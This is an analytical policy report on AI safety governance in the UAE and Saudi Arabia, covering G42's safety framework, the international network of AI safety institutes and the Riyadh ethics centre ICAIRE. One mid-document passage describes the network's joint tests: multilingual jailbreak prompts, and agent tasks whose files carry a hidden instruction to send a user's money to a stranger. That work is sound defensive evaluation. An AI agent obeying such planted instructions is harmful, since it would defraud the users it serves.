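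SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has scored the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% for a criterion it does not mention, 25% for one it partly addresses, and full marks only for exemplary detail. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

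| Area | G42 | Median of 12 companies | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 18% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Safeguards | 24% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and second on governance. Its lead comes almost entirely from governance, since it is one point above the median in the first two areas. The whole industry scored badly, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. Some scores are out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the policy that SaferAI graded.

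Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. A company advised by the people who later score its work has an advantage, even if the scorers are scrupulous. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. But they scored only what companies wrote, and they warn that a company may not follow its own framework. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report that would have contained its test results, although the company had committed to sharing them.

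### The Technology Innovation Institute and Humain

In its press release, the UK government singled out the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, to show that the Seoul promises reached beyond the usual group of American developers. Neither had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four other signatories, including France's Mistral AI, had not published one either, so the failure is not specific to the UAE.

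The Technology Innovation Institute may think its models are too far behind the frontier for the commitments to matter. That would be a reasonable argument for doing few tests, but not for publishing nothing. Magic, a small American company, wrote a policy under which full testing begins only when its models reach a certain score in programming, and METR has drafted an example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier. The institute could have adapted either in a few weeks, and the Abu Dhabi government, which owns it, could have told it to do so.

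Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, after the Seoul summit and the last additions to the official list of signatories, so its absence from the list is not evidence that it refused to sign. But companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, before the first summit, and Humain does not need an invitation to write one. It was not among the 12 companies that METR counted as having such a policy in December 2025. Its chief executive says it is developing its own models, so it should at least state which abilities would lead it to withhold a model. Until it does, Saudi Arabia has nothing comparable to G42's framework, whatever that framework's quality.

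### When the state controls the company

Under the Seoul commitments, the home government is separate from the company, advises on thresholds and receives confidential information. The UAE does not fit this description well because Sheikh Tahnoun both controls G42 and serves as national security adviser. The state could therefore learn of a dangerous test result quickly and stop the project without needing a law, which might work better in an emergency than a slow regulator would. However, Tahnoun would also bear much of the cost of a halt, and outsiders might never learn that he had faced the choice.

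Some evidence suggests that G42 is building real safety practice. It met a deadline that several richer companies missed or nearly missed, named the people responsible, and took advice from two expert outside groups. It also launched a public X-Risks Leaderboard, which assesses models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Publishes Frontier AI Safety Framework to Guide Responsible AI Development*. Staff who run such tests gain skills that an Emirati safety institute could later use. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reports that outside safety experts contribute to the company's internal risk analysis.

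Publishing the text also lets foreigners hold G42 to its promises. Microsoft has invested in the company, and American officials decide whether it gets advanced chips, so both have reasons to ask whether it keeps its word. Their pressure may well be stronger than any a domestic regulator could apply, though it depends on what Microsoft and the US government care about.

Still, G42 largely checks itself. Its executives choose the tests, interpret the results and judge the safeguards, and their superiors approve changes to the rules. Most AI companies, including the American ones, work this way. In Britain or the EU, however, a government agency that does not own the developer can at least disagree with it. None of G42's promises amounts to safety oversight, which only a public body can provide.

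A government can turn such promises into legal duties. Stelling and colleagues describe two places that had done so by the end of 2025. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act by signing a code that requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The UAE could adopt a similar rule for G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, and Saudi Arabia could require Humain to write a framework in the first place. It would be harder to give an agency enough independence to fine companies so close to the state.

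## The network of AI safety institutes and why neither state is in it

An agency that supervised G42 or Humain would need staff who can test AI models. Governments share that skill mainly through the Network, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. Neither Gulf state was a founder, and in July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members. Its public updates give no reason for any country's absence, so the reasons have to be inferred from how the group formed and which members it admitted. Kenya is the most useful comparison. It had endorsed the same Seoul text as the two Gulf states and had no safety institute, but it still became a founding member.

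### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network originated in the Statement of Intent that ten countries and the EU endorsed in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit, their leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not say who the partners would be or how another country could become one. The UK government said the plan was to connect publicly backed bodies similar to its own institute.

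The network's founding members were almost the same group that had endorsed the Statement of Intent. The exceptions were Germany and Italy, which had endorsed it but take part only through the EU, and Kenya, which joined without having endorsed it. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the last founding member in September 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

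The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The US commerce and state departments hosted the meeting, and the United States became the first chair, as ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports. The members chose to work on testing large general-purpose models, assessing the risks of advanced AI, and managing synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or sound). They also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to a US Department of Commerce fact sheet.

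### A new name and the same ten members

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mostly about trust in AI, which he called a necessity.

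The network's name no longer includes the word "safety". The members were already testing models together, so the practical change may be small, but it is visible in what they now discuss. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarised the members' views in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and allow for differences between languages and cultures. They had not agreed whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. In Seoul in 2024, ministers had started from the harm and asked which abilities could cause it.

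The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. It covers how outside evaluators should choose suitable tests, bring out a model's capabilities, and keep records that make results comparable. Individual institutes also wrote about problems the group had left open. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision their results could change. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about chemical weapons.

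UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute's account of that meeting, lists the ten founders as the members. There is no sign that anyone else joined between then and December 2026. Observers are harder to identify because the published lists name only members. People from companies and civil society attended the July meeting, so non-members can take part in some sessions. An Emirati or Saudi official may have done so, but none of the Network's public updates mentions one.

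### How a country becomes a member

The Network had no written procedure for admitting members when it started. Shortly before its first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as more a group of separate bodies than an organization in its own right. CSIS found that its members decided by consensus, or let each country opt in to a project, because they had not agreed on any other method. If they also admit new members by consensus, any one of the ten can keep a country out. The later updates do not describe an admission procedure either.

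Two proposals from 2024 would have made the membership rules clearer. CSIS suggested that applicants should first show that they had enough expertise to contribute. Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership. Countries with an established institute would vote and see everything the group shares. Countries with newer safety work would join working groups and see some of the material, while observers would advise on particular projects. They described the UAE as a non-member close to the frontier and used it to argue for expansion. The middle level would have suited the UAE well, but nothing in the later updates suggests that the members adopted the three levels.

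The closest thing to an eligibility test is the mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued in San Francisco. It describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation, which allows a government to take part through an office that is not a safety institute.

These bodies can be small. In autumn 2024, CSIS put the typical institute's budget at around $10 million a year and the staff of the more established ones at 20 to 30 people. Britain's institute was the exception, with a budget of about £50 million. Not all of the institutes are part of a ministry. Singapore's belongs to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's to a government-funded research organisation.

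A lack of money therefore does not explain why the Gulf states are outside the network. The UAE's AI minister has put the cost of Stargate UAE at more than $30 billion, about 3,000 times what a typical institute spends in a year. Hiring skilled evaluators may be harder than funding an institute, because AI companies want the same people.

### Kenya joined without an institute

Kenya sent Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology, to the network's first meeting in San Francisco, according to *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the country's public broadcaster, KBC. Thigo, a diplomat and technology policy specialist, works in the office of the president (ECOSOC, *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*, 2025), and his own office is not a testing laboratory. Around the time of the meeting, neither Kenya nor Australia had said whether it would create an institute.

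This standard was looser than the one the hosts had announced. The American departments had said the meeting would bring together technical experts from each member's safety institute or an equivalent government-backed body, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. The UAE could easily have met the standard Kenya met, since it had a minister for AI with his own office. Saudi Arabia could have sent SDAIA.

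Kenya was the only African country among the founders, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* points out, and without it the group would have had no member from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. An Arab state could have argued for membership on similar regional grounds. Kenya has since also contributed to the network's practical work.

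### What the members have tested

The institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore led a first joint test before the San Francisco meeting. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the test, calls it a "proof-of-concept". The test covered one model, and its main purpose was to learn how several countries could run a test together.

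A larger exercise then examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore's institute led it and ran the tests, while the other participants helped translate the questions and judged the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The exercise covered two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral AI and Google's Gemma 2. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

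The English set had 699 prompts. About a third were jailbreaks, which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments. Where the two disagreed, the human judgment was used.

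The human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. The testers did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of them. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

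The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often, the tested model had given harmful help after a warning, and the AI judge had passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned the legal issues but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI judge passed this answer, but the human judge failed it. A government that wanted to test models in its own language could not rely on an AI judge alone.

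The percentages are not very important now because both models date from 2024, the testers ran most languages only once, and few people checked each language. Vij and colleagues say they were less interested in the results than in finding a method that several countries could use.

The next exercise dealt with agents, AI models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Britain led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's part had 158 tasks in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

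Some of these tasks asked the agent to do something plainly wrong, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A safe agent would ignore the instruction and finish the job. The testers used simulated tools, so no failure could do real harm. They tested a large closed model and a smaller open one, and this time used two AI judges as well as human ones.

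Kenya's team wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agent needed for them. This was a modest contribution, perhaps a few weeks' work for a small team, but the other material on fraud and leaks came from existing public collections. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not named as a participant in either of the two later exercises, so members evidently do not have to join every test.

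### The missing language

Neither of the two later tests covered Arabic. The institutes chose languages their staff spoke fluently, and no Arab state is a member. But both tests included Farsi even though Iran is not a member either, so the members could presumably have found Arabic speakers too if they had made it a priority. The two Gulf governments are therefore only partly responsible for the omission of Arabic.

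An Arab member would still have helped, because translation alone is not enough. Canada's institute found this when its translators wrote prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but its judges assessed the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some of the requests were legal in Canada, so those prompts tested nothing. Arabic would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since more than 20 countries use it and their laws on privacy, insults and religion differ widely. Emirati and Saudi testers could say which answers would cause harm in their own countries.

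Emirati and Saudi testers might also bring their governments' views on what people should be free to discuss. A Saudi official might count it as a safety success when a model refuses questions about political opposition, and testers from Canada or France would probably disagree. The Network could avoid much of this argument by starting an Arabic test with fraud and jailbreaks, on which governments disagree less.

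### The nearest testing bodies in the two states

In July 2025 the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai published *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, a policy brief that makes the case for an Emirati AI safety institute. It argues that the UAE has built and adopted a lot of AI without becoming a leader in AI security. The brief does not commit the government to anything, but it shows that people in the UAE have considered the idea.

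The UAE has also created a federal authority for AI, data and cybersecurity, chaired by Omar Al Olama, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*. On paper, this is the public body best placed to run evaluations, because testing a model's hacking ability requires people who understand both AI and network security. It is unclear whether the authority has the power to test models or demand information from developers. Having both powers would give the UAE more authority in these areas than most members of the Network have, but if the body's job is mainly to help ministries use AI, it will add little to safety oversight.

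The UAE does take an interest in cultural testing. Its "AI in the ring" initiative is meant to ensure that AI models reflect local culture and values, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 'AI in the ring'*. A model could do well on such tests and still help someone plan a cyberattack. But cultural testing needs Arabic prompts and people who can judge the answers, and a safety team would need them too. The Network's members also agree that evaluators should take culture into account, so the UAE could offer this experience if it joined.

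G42's public X-Risks Leaderboard is the Emirati work that most resembles a safety institute's. But G42 is a company with an interest in how its own models score. The government could ask the Technology Innovation Institute or the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence to do similar work in public. Singapore already houses its safety institute in a university.

In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA is the obvious candidate to join the network, since it already represents the kingdom on AI abroad. It is unclear whether the Saudi government plans a safety institute, or whether SDAIA has tested any model for dangerous abilities. Even a small published test would settle the question of testing if it named the model and gave the method and results, whereas an ethics guideline or training course would not.

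Either state could also start by making an agreement with a single foreign institute, which would not require the consent of all ten members. Several members did this before the Network existed. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to work closely together, and Britain made separate arrangements with Canada and France. CSIS's autumn 2024 account of these early agreements includes none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It is unclear whether either has made one since.

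### Possible reasons for their absence

The simplest explanation, which fits the events of 2024 well, is that nobody invited the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The founding group came from the countries that had endorsed the Statement of Intent, and American officials announced the one addition. Nothing in the public record shows that either state applied or was turned down.

American officials called the Network's ten members "initial", which suggests that they expected more, but it has not added any in the two years since. India is still outside, even though it hosted the 2026 summit, where the members had planned to meet. Most other governments that endorsed the summit declarations are also absent, so the absence of the UAE and Saudi Arabia is weak evidence about either state in particular. However, a government that badly wanted to join could have asked publicly, and neither appears to have campaigned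 for membership.

The lack of a safety institute is a weaker explanation. Kenya had none, and the mission statement allows for other government offices. Kenya may have been a special case, if the founders wanted an African member and were willing to be flexible. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia have far more money than Kenya and have had two years since then to set up a small testing team, so they can fix the lack of an institute themselves if that is what holds them back.

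Distrust over security deserves more weight, at least for 2024. Testers learn how to get around a model's safeguards and may see confidential details of how it works. Adan and colleagues, thinking chiefly of China, warned that existing members might not want to share this information with countries that they saw as rivals or that had weaker cybersecurity. The UAE was not a rival of the United States, but American officials worried about its links with China, and it had to cut its AI ties there to get advanced chips. An American official could reasonably have wanted to resolve that concern before sharing test methods.

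The relationship has since become closer. The UAE Embassy in Washington has welcomed the White House's decision to authorise chip exports, and the UAE has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for AI. The embassy calls the two countries' partnership "trusted and enduring", but the chip exports are stronger evidence of trust than the embassy's description. If Washington trusts the UAE with the hardware, there seems little reason to stop an Emirati team from helping to write Arabic fraud tests. Much of the Network's joint work uses public material, and Singapore's institute put the prompts from the language test online. Distrust could justify excluding a country from tests of weapons knowledge or hacking, but it is a poor reason to exclude it from the Network altogether.

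The UAE's public statements suggest that indifference does not explain its absence from the network. In May 2023, before the first summit, Al Olama argued that governments could not wait for technology executives to settle the rules with lawmakers, according to The National's *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* (2023). The cabinet approved an official position on international AI policy in October 2024, about three weeks before the San Francisco meeting, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024). Al Olama's office and the foreign ministry prepared it together, so the UAE had officials working on AI diplomacy at the time. Al Olama has continued to call for stronger global rules, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails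 to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*.

These statements are more about who controls AI and who benefits from it than about how to test it. A government can care a lot about having a voice in global rules while caring very little about measuring whether a model can help make a virus. Building a testing team takes years, far longer than preparing a speech, and the team's results may embarrass a state-owned company or an important foreign tenant. It therefore remains plausible that the UAE is interested in diplomacy but not in testing. There is less evidence about Saudi Arabia, beyond its endorsement of the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

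The two governments may also prefer other forums. CSIS points out that the many international bodies working on AI compete for the time of a few qualified officials. A larger forum gives a government more visibility, and the UAE may expect more influence from hosting a summit than from joining a technical group that other countries founded. There is also a new Chinese alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) identifies Ethiopia as one of them but does not list the rest, so it does not show whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia signed.

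But few of these forums require a country to stay out of the Network. France, Japan and Britain belong to it and take part in the summits and the OECD's work on AI. A preference for other forums explains the Gulf states' absence only if their officials are short of time or believe that another body already does the Network's job. Saudi Arabia could argue that ICAIRE, its centre in Riyadh, does so, although ICAIRE works on ethics and the Network works on testing.

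## The UNESCO-affiliated AI ethics centre in Riyadh

Saudi Arabia's most visible contribution to international AI institutions is the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), which began work in Riyadh in 2023. It trains people, hosts meetings and promotes UNESCO's principles on AI ethics. None of the work it publicises involves testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and its reported mandate gives it no power over developers. UNESCO neither runs nor funds the centre, so the link between them is weaker than Saudi coverage often suggests.

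### What Category 2 status means

A Category 2 centre is an institute that works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of UNESCO. The *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (UNESCO, 2016) sets out the terms, which UNESCO's General Conference of member states adopted in 2013. The Executive Board returned to the subject in *Instituts et centres de catégorie 2* (UNESCO, 2019), so some details may have changed. But the draft resolution that UNESCO (2019) prepared for an AI centre in Slovenia still cited the 2013 strategy.

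A government proposes such a centre, and UNESCO's Director-General studies whether it is feasible. The Executive Board, a smaller group of member states, then makes a recommendation to the General Conference, which decides. Finally, the Director-General signs an agreement with the government.

The model agreement attached to the strategy requires the host government to provide all the money or other resources that the centre needs to run. UNESCO may lend experts or exchange staff, but it contributes nothing to administration. The host country or the centre also pays for the evaluation that helps decide whether the centre keeps its status.

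The host government and UNESCO's Director-General each have one representative on the centre's board. Any member state that has joined the centre's work may also ask for a seat. The board appoints the centre's director and approves its budget and annual work plan. UNESCO's representative is a full member who can examine the accounts and object to a plan, but neither the strategy nor the model agreement gives UNESCO a veto. The model agreement doesn't specify who chairs the board.

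In return for the host's funding, the centre may use the UNESCO logo and write "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its title. This probably helps it abroad, since an official in Tunis may accept training more readily from a UNESCO centre than from a Saudi government agency. The centre must also work beyond Saudi Arabia and send UNESCO a report every two years.

The status lasts up to six years at a time. At least six months before it expires, the Director-General reviews what the centre has contributed to UNESCO's programme, and the Executive Board decides whether to end the arrangement. Either side can also withdraw early without penalty. If the money runs out, the host has six months to look for more before the Director-General may propose cancelling the status.

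A centre could therefore lose its status by doing too little, breaking its agreement or running out of money. The grounds for review do not include the host government's own use of AI. The status is not rare, since UNESCO has more than 100 such centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*.

### From proposal to statute

Saudi Arabia first took its proposal to UNESCO in March 2022, with support from Kuwait and Oman, Economy Middle East reports. The Saudi cabinet approved the centre on 25 July 2023, while the government was still discussing the centre's status with UNESCO, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Include AI Center under UNESCO*. The cabinet gave ICAIRE financial and administrative independence and legal personality, which lets it sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

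UNESCO's General Conference granted the centre Category 2 status in November 2023. The rules required a feasibility study first, which would be the best guide to UNESCO's view of the centre's finances and independence. Saudi Gazette's report of the decision does not mention the study.

The agreement followed in September 2024 at the Global AI Summit, a Riyadh conference separate from the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley. Its parties are the Saudi government, UNESCO and ICAIRE, whereas UNESCO's model agreement has only a government and UNESCO. Abdullah Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, who also chaired ICAIRE's board, signed for the Saudi government, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, signed for UNESCO. The article names no separate signatory for ICAIRE.

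If the agreement has the standard six-year term, its first renewal will come in about 2030. It could be later, because the term starts only when both sides have completed their legal formalities.

In August 2026 the cabinet approved a 23-article statute for the centre, and the official gazette published it. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*, ICAIRE is to support AI research, raise awareness of AI ethics, make recommendations and build skills, and its work covers all UNESCO member states. The statute also allows it to open branches abroad, offer technical consulting, publish reports and join international organisations.

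The statute gives ICAIRE legal personality and independence, which the cabinet had already granted three years earlier. Middle East AI News describes the approval as a procedural step. The approval probably makes it easier for ICAIRE to sign contracts and hire people under settled rules.

### Who controls the centre

Under the statute, a board of directors sets ICAIRE's plans and internal rules and monitors its finances, according to Akhbaar 24's *تنظيم المركز الدولي لأبحاث وأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي بالرياض*. Neither Akhbaar 24 nor MENA Startup Digest reports who appoints or chairs the board. The published accounts therefore give no reason to think the statute ended the SDAIA president's role as chairman, but they do not confirm that he still holds it.

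Okaz reports that when the cabinet approved the statute, Alghamdi, speaking as SDAIA's president, said his agency cooperates with the centre. This makes them sound like separate organisations, but he could have said the same if he led both.

Other descriptions put the centre closer to SDAIA. OECD's *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), an entry that a Saudi government contact submitted to the OECD's database of AI policies, lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation. Economy Middle East calls ICAIRE one of SDAIA's most notable efforts on AI ethics and adds that the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs SDAIA's board. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain. If ICAIRE publicly criticised Humain's models, it would be criticising a company that answers to the same man as SDAIA.

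Being close to a ministry is not unusual for a Category 2 centre. A draft agreement between UNESCO and India, for example, covers an ocean information centre that belongs to the Indian Ministry of Earth Sciences. But ICAIRE needs more independence than an ocean centre, because honest advice on AI ethics is more likely to embarrass a government than ocean forecasts are.

The reports on the statute give no budget for the centre. Under UNESCO's standard terms, the Saudi government would have to cover the centre's running costs. ICAIRE may also charge fees and accept donations, grants, bequests and endowments. This income could make the centre less dependent on the state, but it could also come from companies whose products the centre advises on. Google Cloud and Microsoft are already partners in one of its main training programmes. A published list of donors and amounts would let outsiders judge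 whether this is a problem.

### The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

ICAIRE bases its programmes on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT and two years before the Bletchley summit. It is not a treaty, and UNESCO cannot penalise a government that ignores it. It is based on human rights and human dignity, and its principles include fairness, transparency and accountability. It also opposes using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, in which a government ranks people by their behaviour.

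An official applying a principle such as fairness must first work out what to check. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language analysis, *هل تصبح السعودية مركزاً عالمياً لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, uses hospitals to explain the difficulty. A program that reads X-rays may do well on average but fail more often for a group of patients who were rare in its training data. Someone has to compare its missed diagnoses and false alarms between groups to find this out. If a hospital makes an illness-prediction program more sensitive, the program catches more cases but may also send more healthy people for unnecessary tests. People can measure how many errors of each kind to expect, but they still have to decide which kind is worse.

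UNESCO's main tool for putting the Recommendation into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which it developed in 2023. It has 195 questions about a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. It does not test AI models.

The results so far suggest that governments find it easier to assign responsibility for AI than to write laws about it. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 96% of the countries assessed had named a ministry or agency responsible for AI. Coverage of the questions was about 71% for governance arrangements, 48% for technology and infrastructure, and 41% for law and regulation.

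By September 2026, 58 countries had completed the assessment, according to Arab News' *UNESCO’s Ethics of AI forum opens in Riyadh* (2026). Saudi Arabia completed it in 2025. UNESCO's deputy head, Asa Regner, told the forum in Riyadh that 109 member states had taken steps to implement the Recommendation, according to Arab News' *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*.

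### What the centre has produced

Most of ICAIRE's output is training. Its Elevate programme teaches women about AI and machine learning, mainly in developing countries. The centre wants to train 25,000 women by 2027 and mentions more than 100 countries. The programme has had at least two cohorts, but the summary on its website does not include the number of women who have finished. Regner told the Riyadh forum that women make up only 26% of employees in data and AI, so the programme addresses a shortage. Some graduates may later work on AI safety, though a general course in machine learning would not by itself prepare them to test a frontier model.

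In September 2026 the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) announced that it would train 10,000 AI leaders with ICAIRE over two years, according to Okaz's *«إيسيسكو»: برنامج لتأهيل 10 آلاف قائد في الذكاء الاصطناعي بالعالم الإسلامي* (2026). One group of trainees consists of ministers, senior officials, diplomats and members of parliament from ICESCO's 53 member states, and the other of professionals, researchers, business people and students. The course has four tracks, covering the basics of AI, its advanced uses, ethics and governance, and strategic decisions. A first cohort has already graduated, although Okaz does not give its size.

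This programme could do more for oversight than Elevate, because its graduates may decide whether a regulator exists and what it can demand, but much depends on what they learn. A minister who has spent a day working through a real evaluation, including what it did not measure, would be harder for a company to mislead than one who has only heard a lecture on fairness.

ICAIRE also held an international AI Olympiad in Riyadh in 2024 with UNESCO and Slovenia's AI centre. Ninety young people from 25 countries took part, and 44 won awards. ICAIRE has produced a glossary of AI terms in three languages. With a union of news agencies, it ran an online workshop for more than 350 media professionals on AI ethics and hallucinations, which are confident-sounding false statements made by AI models.

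ICAIRE's work on Arabic-language AI is harder to assess. Middle East AI News lists two UNESCO priorities that ICAIRE advances, Elevate and support for North African countries developing this technology, but gives no number of projects, countries or models for the second. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the work could matter because a model trained mainly on data from other societies may handle Arabic, or Arab patients, less accurately. The Network's joint tests have so far left out Arabic, and ICAIRE and North African universities could help add it.

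The centre's public record contains little research. The newsroom on ICAIRE's website listed 12 items, and only one announced a completed study, on AI and the future of Saudi data centres, which ICAIRE wrote with the Riyadh energy research centre KAPSARC. Four items described visits by diplomats or journalists, and two covered television interviews with Abdulrahman Habib, then the centre's president. Another was a call for researchers to contribute to a project on AI ethics principles and practices. A newsroom is not a full list of publications, but research centres usually announce their best work, so ICAIRE has probably not produced much research.

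The centre's website names its director, Majid Alshehry, and six other team members, but this list may not include all of its staff.

### The appeal with Kenya

At a session in 2025, Saudi Arabia and Kenya jointly asked other countries to join the Global Network of Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Centers. The UN supports this project under the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that its members adopted in 2024. The project is meant to spread AI education and skills and is separate from the network of safety institutes. ICAIRE hosted the session in Riyadh with the two governments, according to Saudi Gazette.

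Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China, India, Kazakhstan, and Trinidad and Tobago said they would join through national AI centres. ICAIRE and a governance centre at Fudan University in China also intended to join. Cisco, Oracle and WorldQuant University offered to support the training. The organisers expected to adopt a charter at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, argued at the session that countries need better-prepared institutions to adopt AI safely. Kenya belongs to the Network, so an interest in capacity-building does not explain why Saudi Arabia has not joined.

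### ICAIRE compared with a safety institute

ICAIRE and a typical safety institute differ most in whether they examine AI models themselves.

| Function | ICAIRE | Typical safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | None reported | Sometimes, by agreement with the developer |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | None reported | Central activity |
| Incident reports | No reported role | May monitor incidents; usually cannot demand reports |
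| Advice | AI ethics and policy, for governments, universities and companies | Risks of advanced models and how to test them |
| Training | Main activity, with targets of 25,000 women and 10,000 leaders | Limited; specialists learn from joint tests |
| Power to compel developers | None reported | Usually none; the EU's AI Office is an exception |

ICAIRE's reported mandate, which includes research, technical consulting and technical reports, does not prohibit it from testing models. It could start by running Arabic safety tests on a publicly downloadable model, which would not require the developer's permission. Testing ALLaM, a Saudi model for Arabic, would be more revealing, because the centre would have to decide whether to publish results that might embarrass its own government.

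Incident reports would be harder to obtain. A company has little reason to tell an ethics centre that its model leaked private data or helped an attacker, unless the law requires it to or the company trusts the centre to keep the details confidential. ICAIRE has no known legal power to require reports, and its ties to SDAIA might make foreign companies cautious about volunteering them.

### Whether ethics work leads to oversight

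Jawaher Al-Oufaisan, an adviser at ICAIRE, argues that governments should respond to rapid AI progress by speeding up governance rather than slowing innovation. In Arab News' *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (2026), she recommends policies that governments can update continually, more exchange between countries, and assessments that show policymakers where they stand before they write rules. She describes ICAIRE's role as helping countries turn the UNESCO Recommendation into policies they can carry out.

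This argument has considerable merit. A regulator needs officials who understand AI, and a readiness assessment can show a minister which laws are missing. The EU followed a similar path. Its expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Ethics can also lead directly to questions about testing. Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's chief of bioethics, said in Riyadh that people debating the pace of AI should also look at how companies develop and test their systems, according to Arab News' *AI’s human cost takes center stage in Riyadh*.

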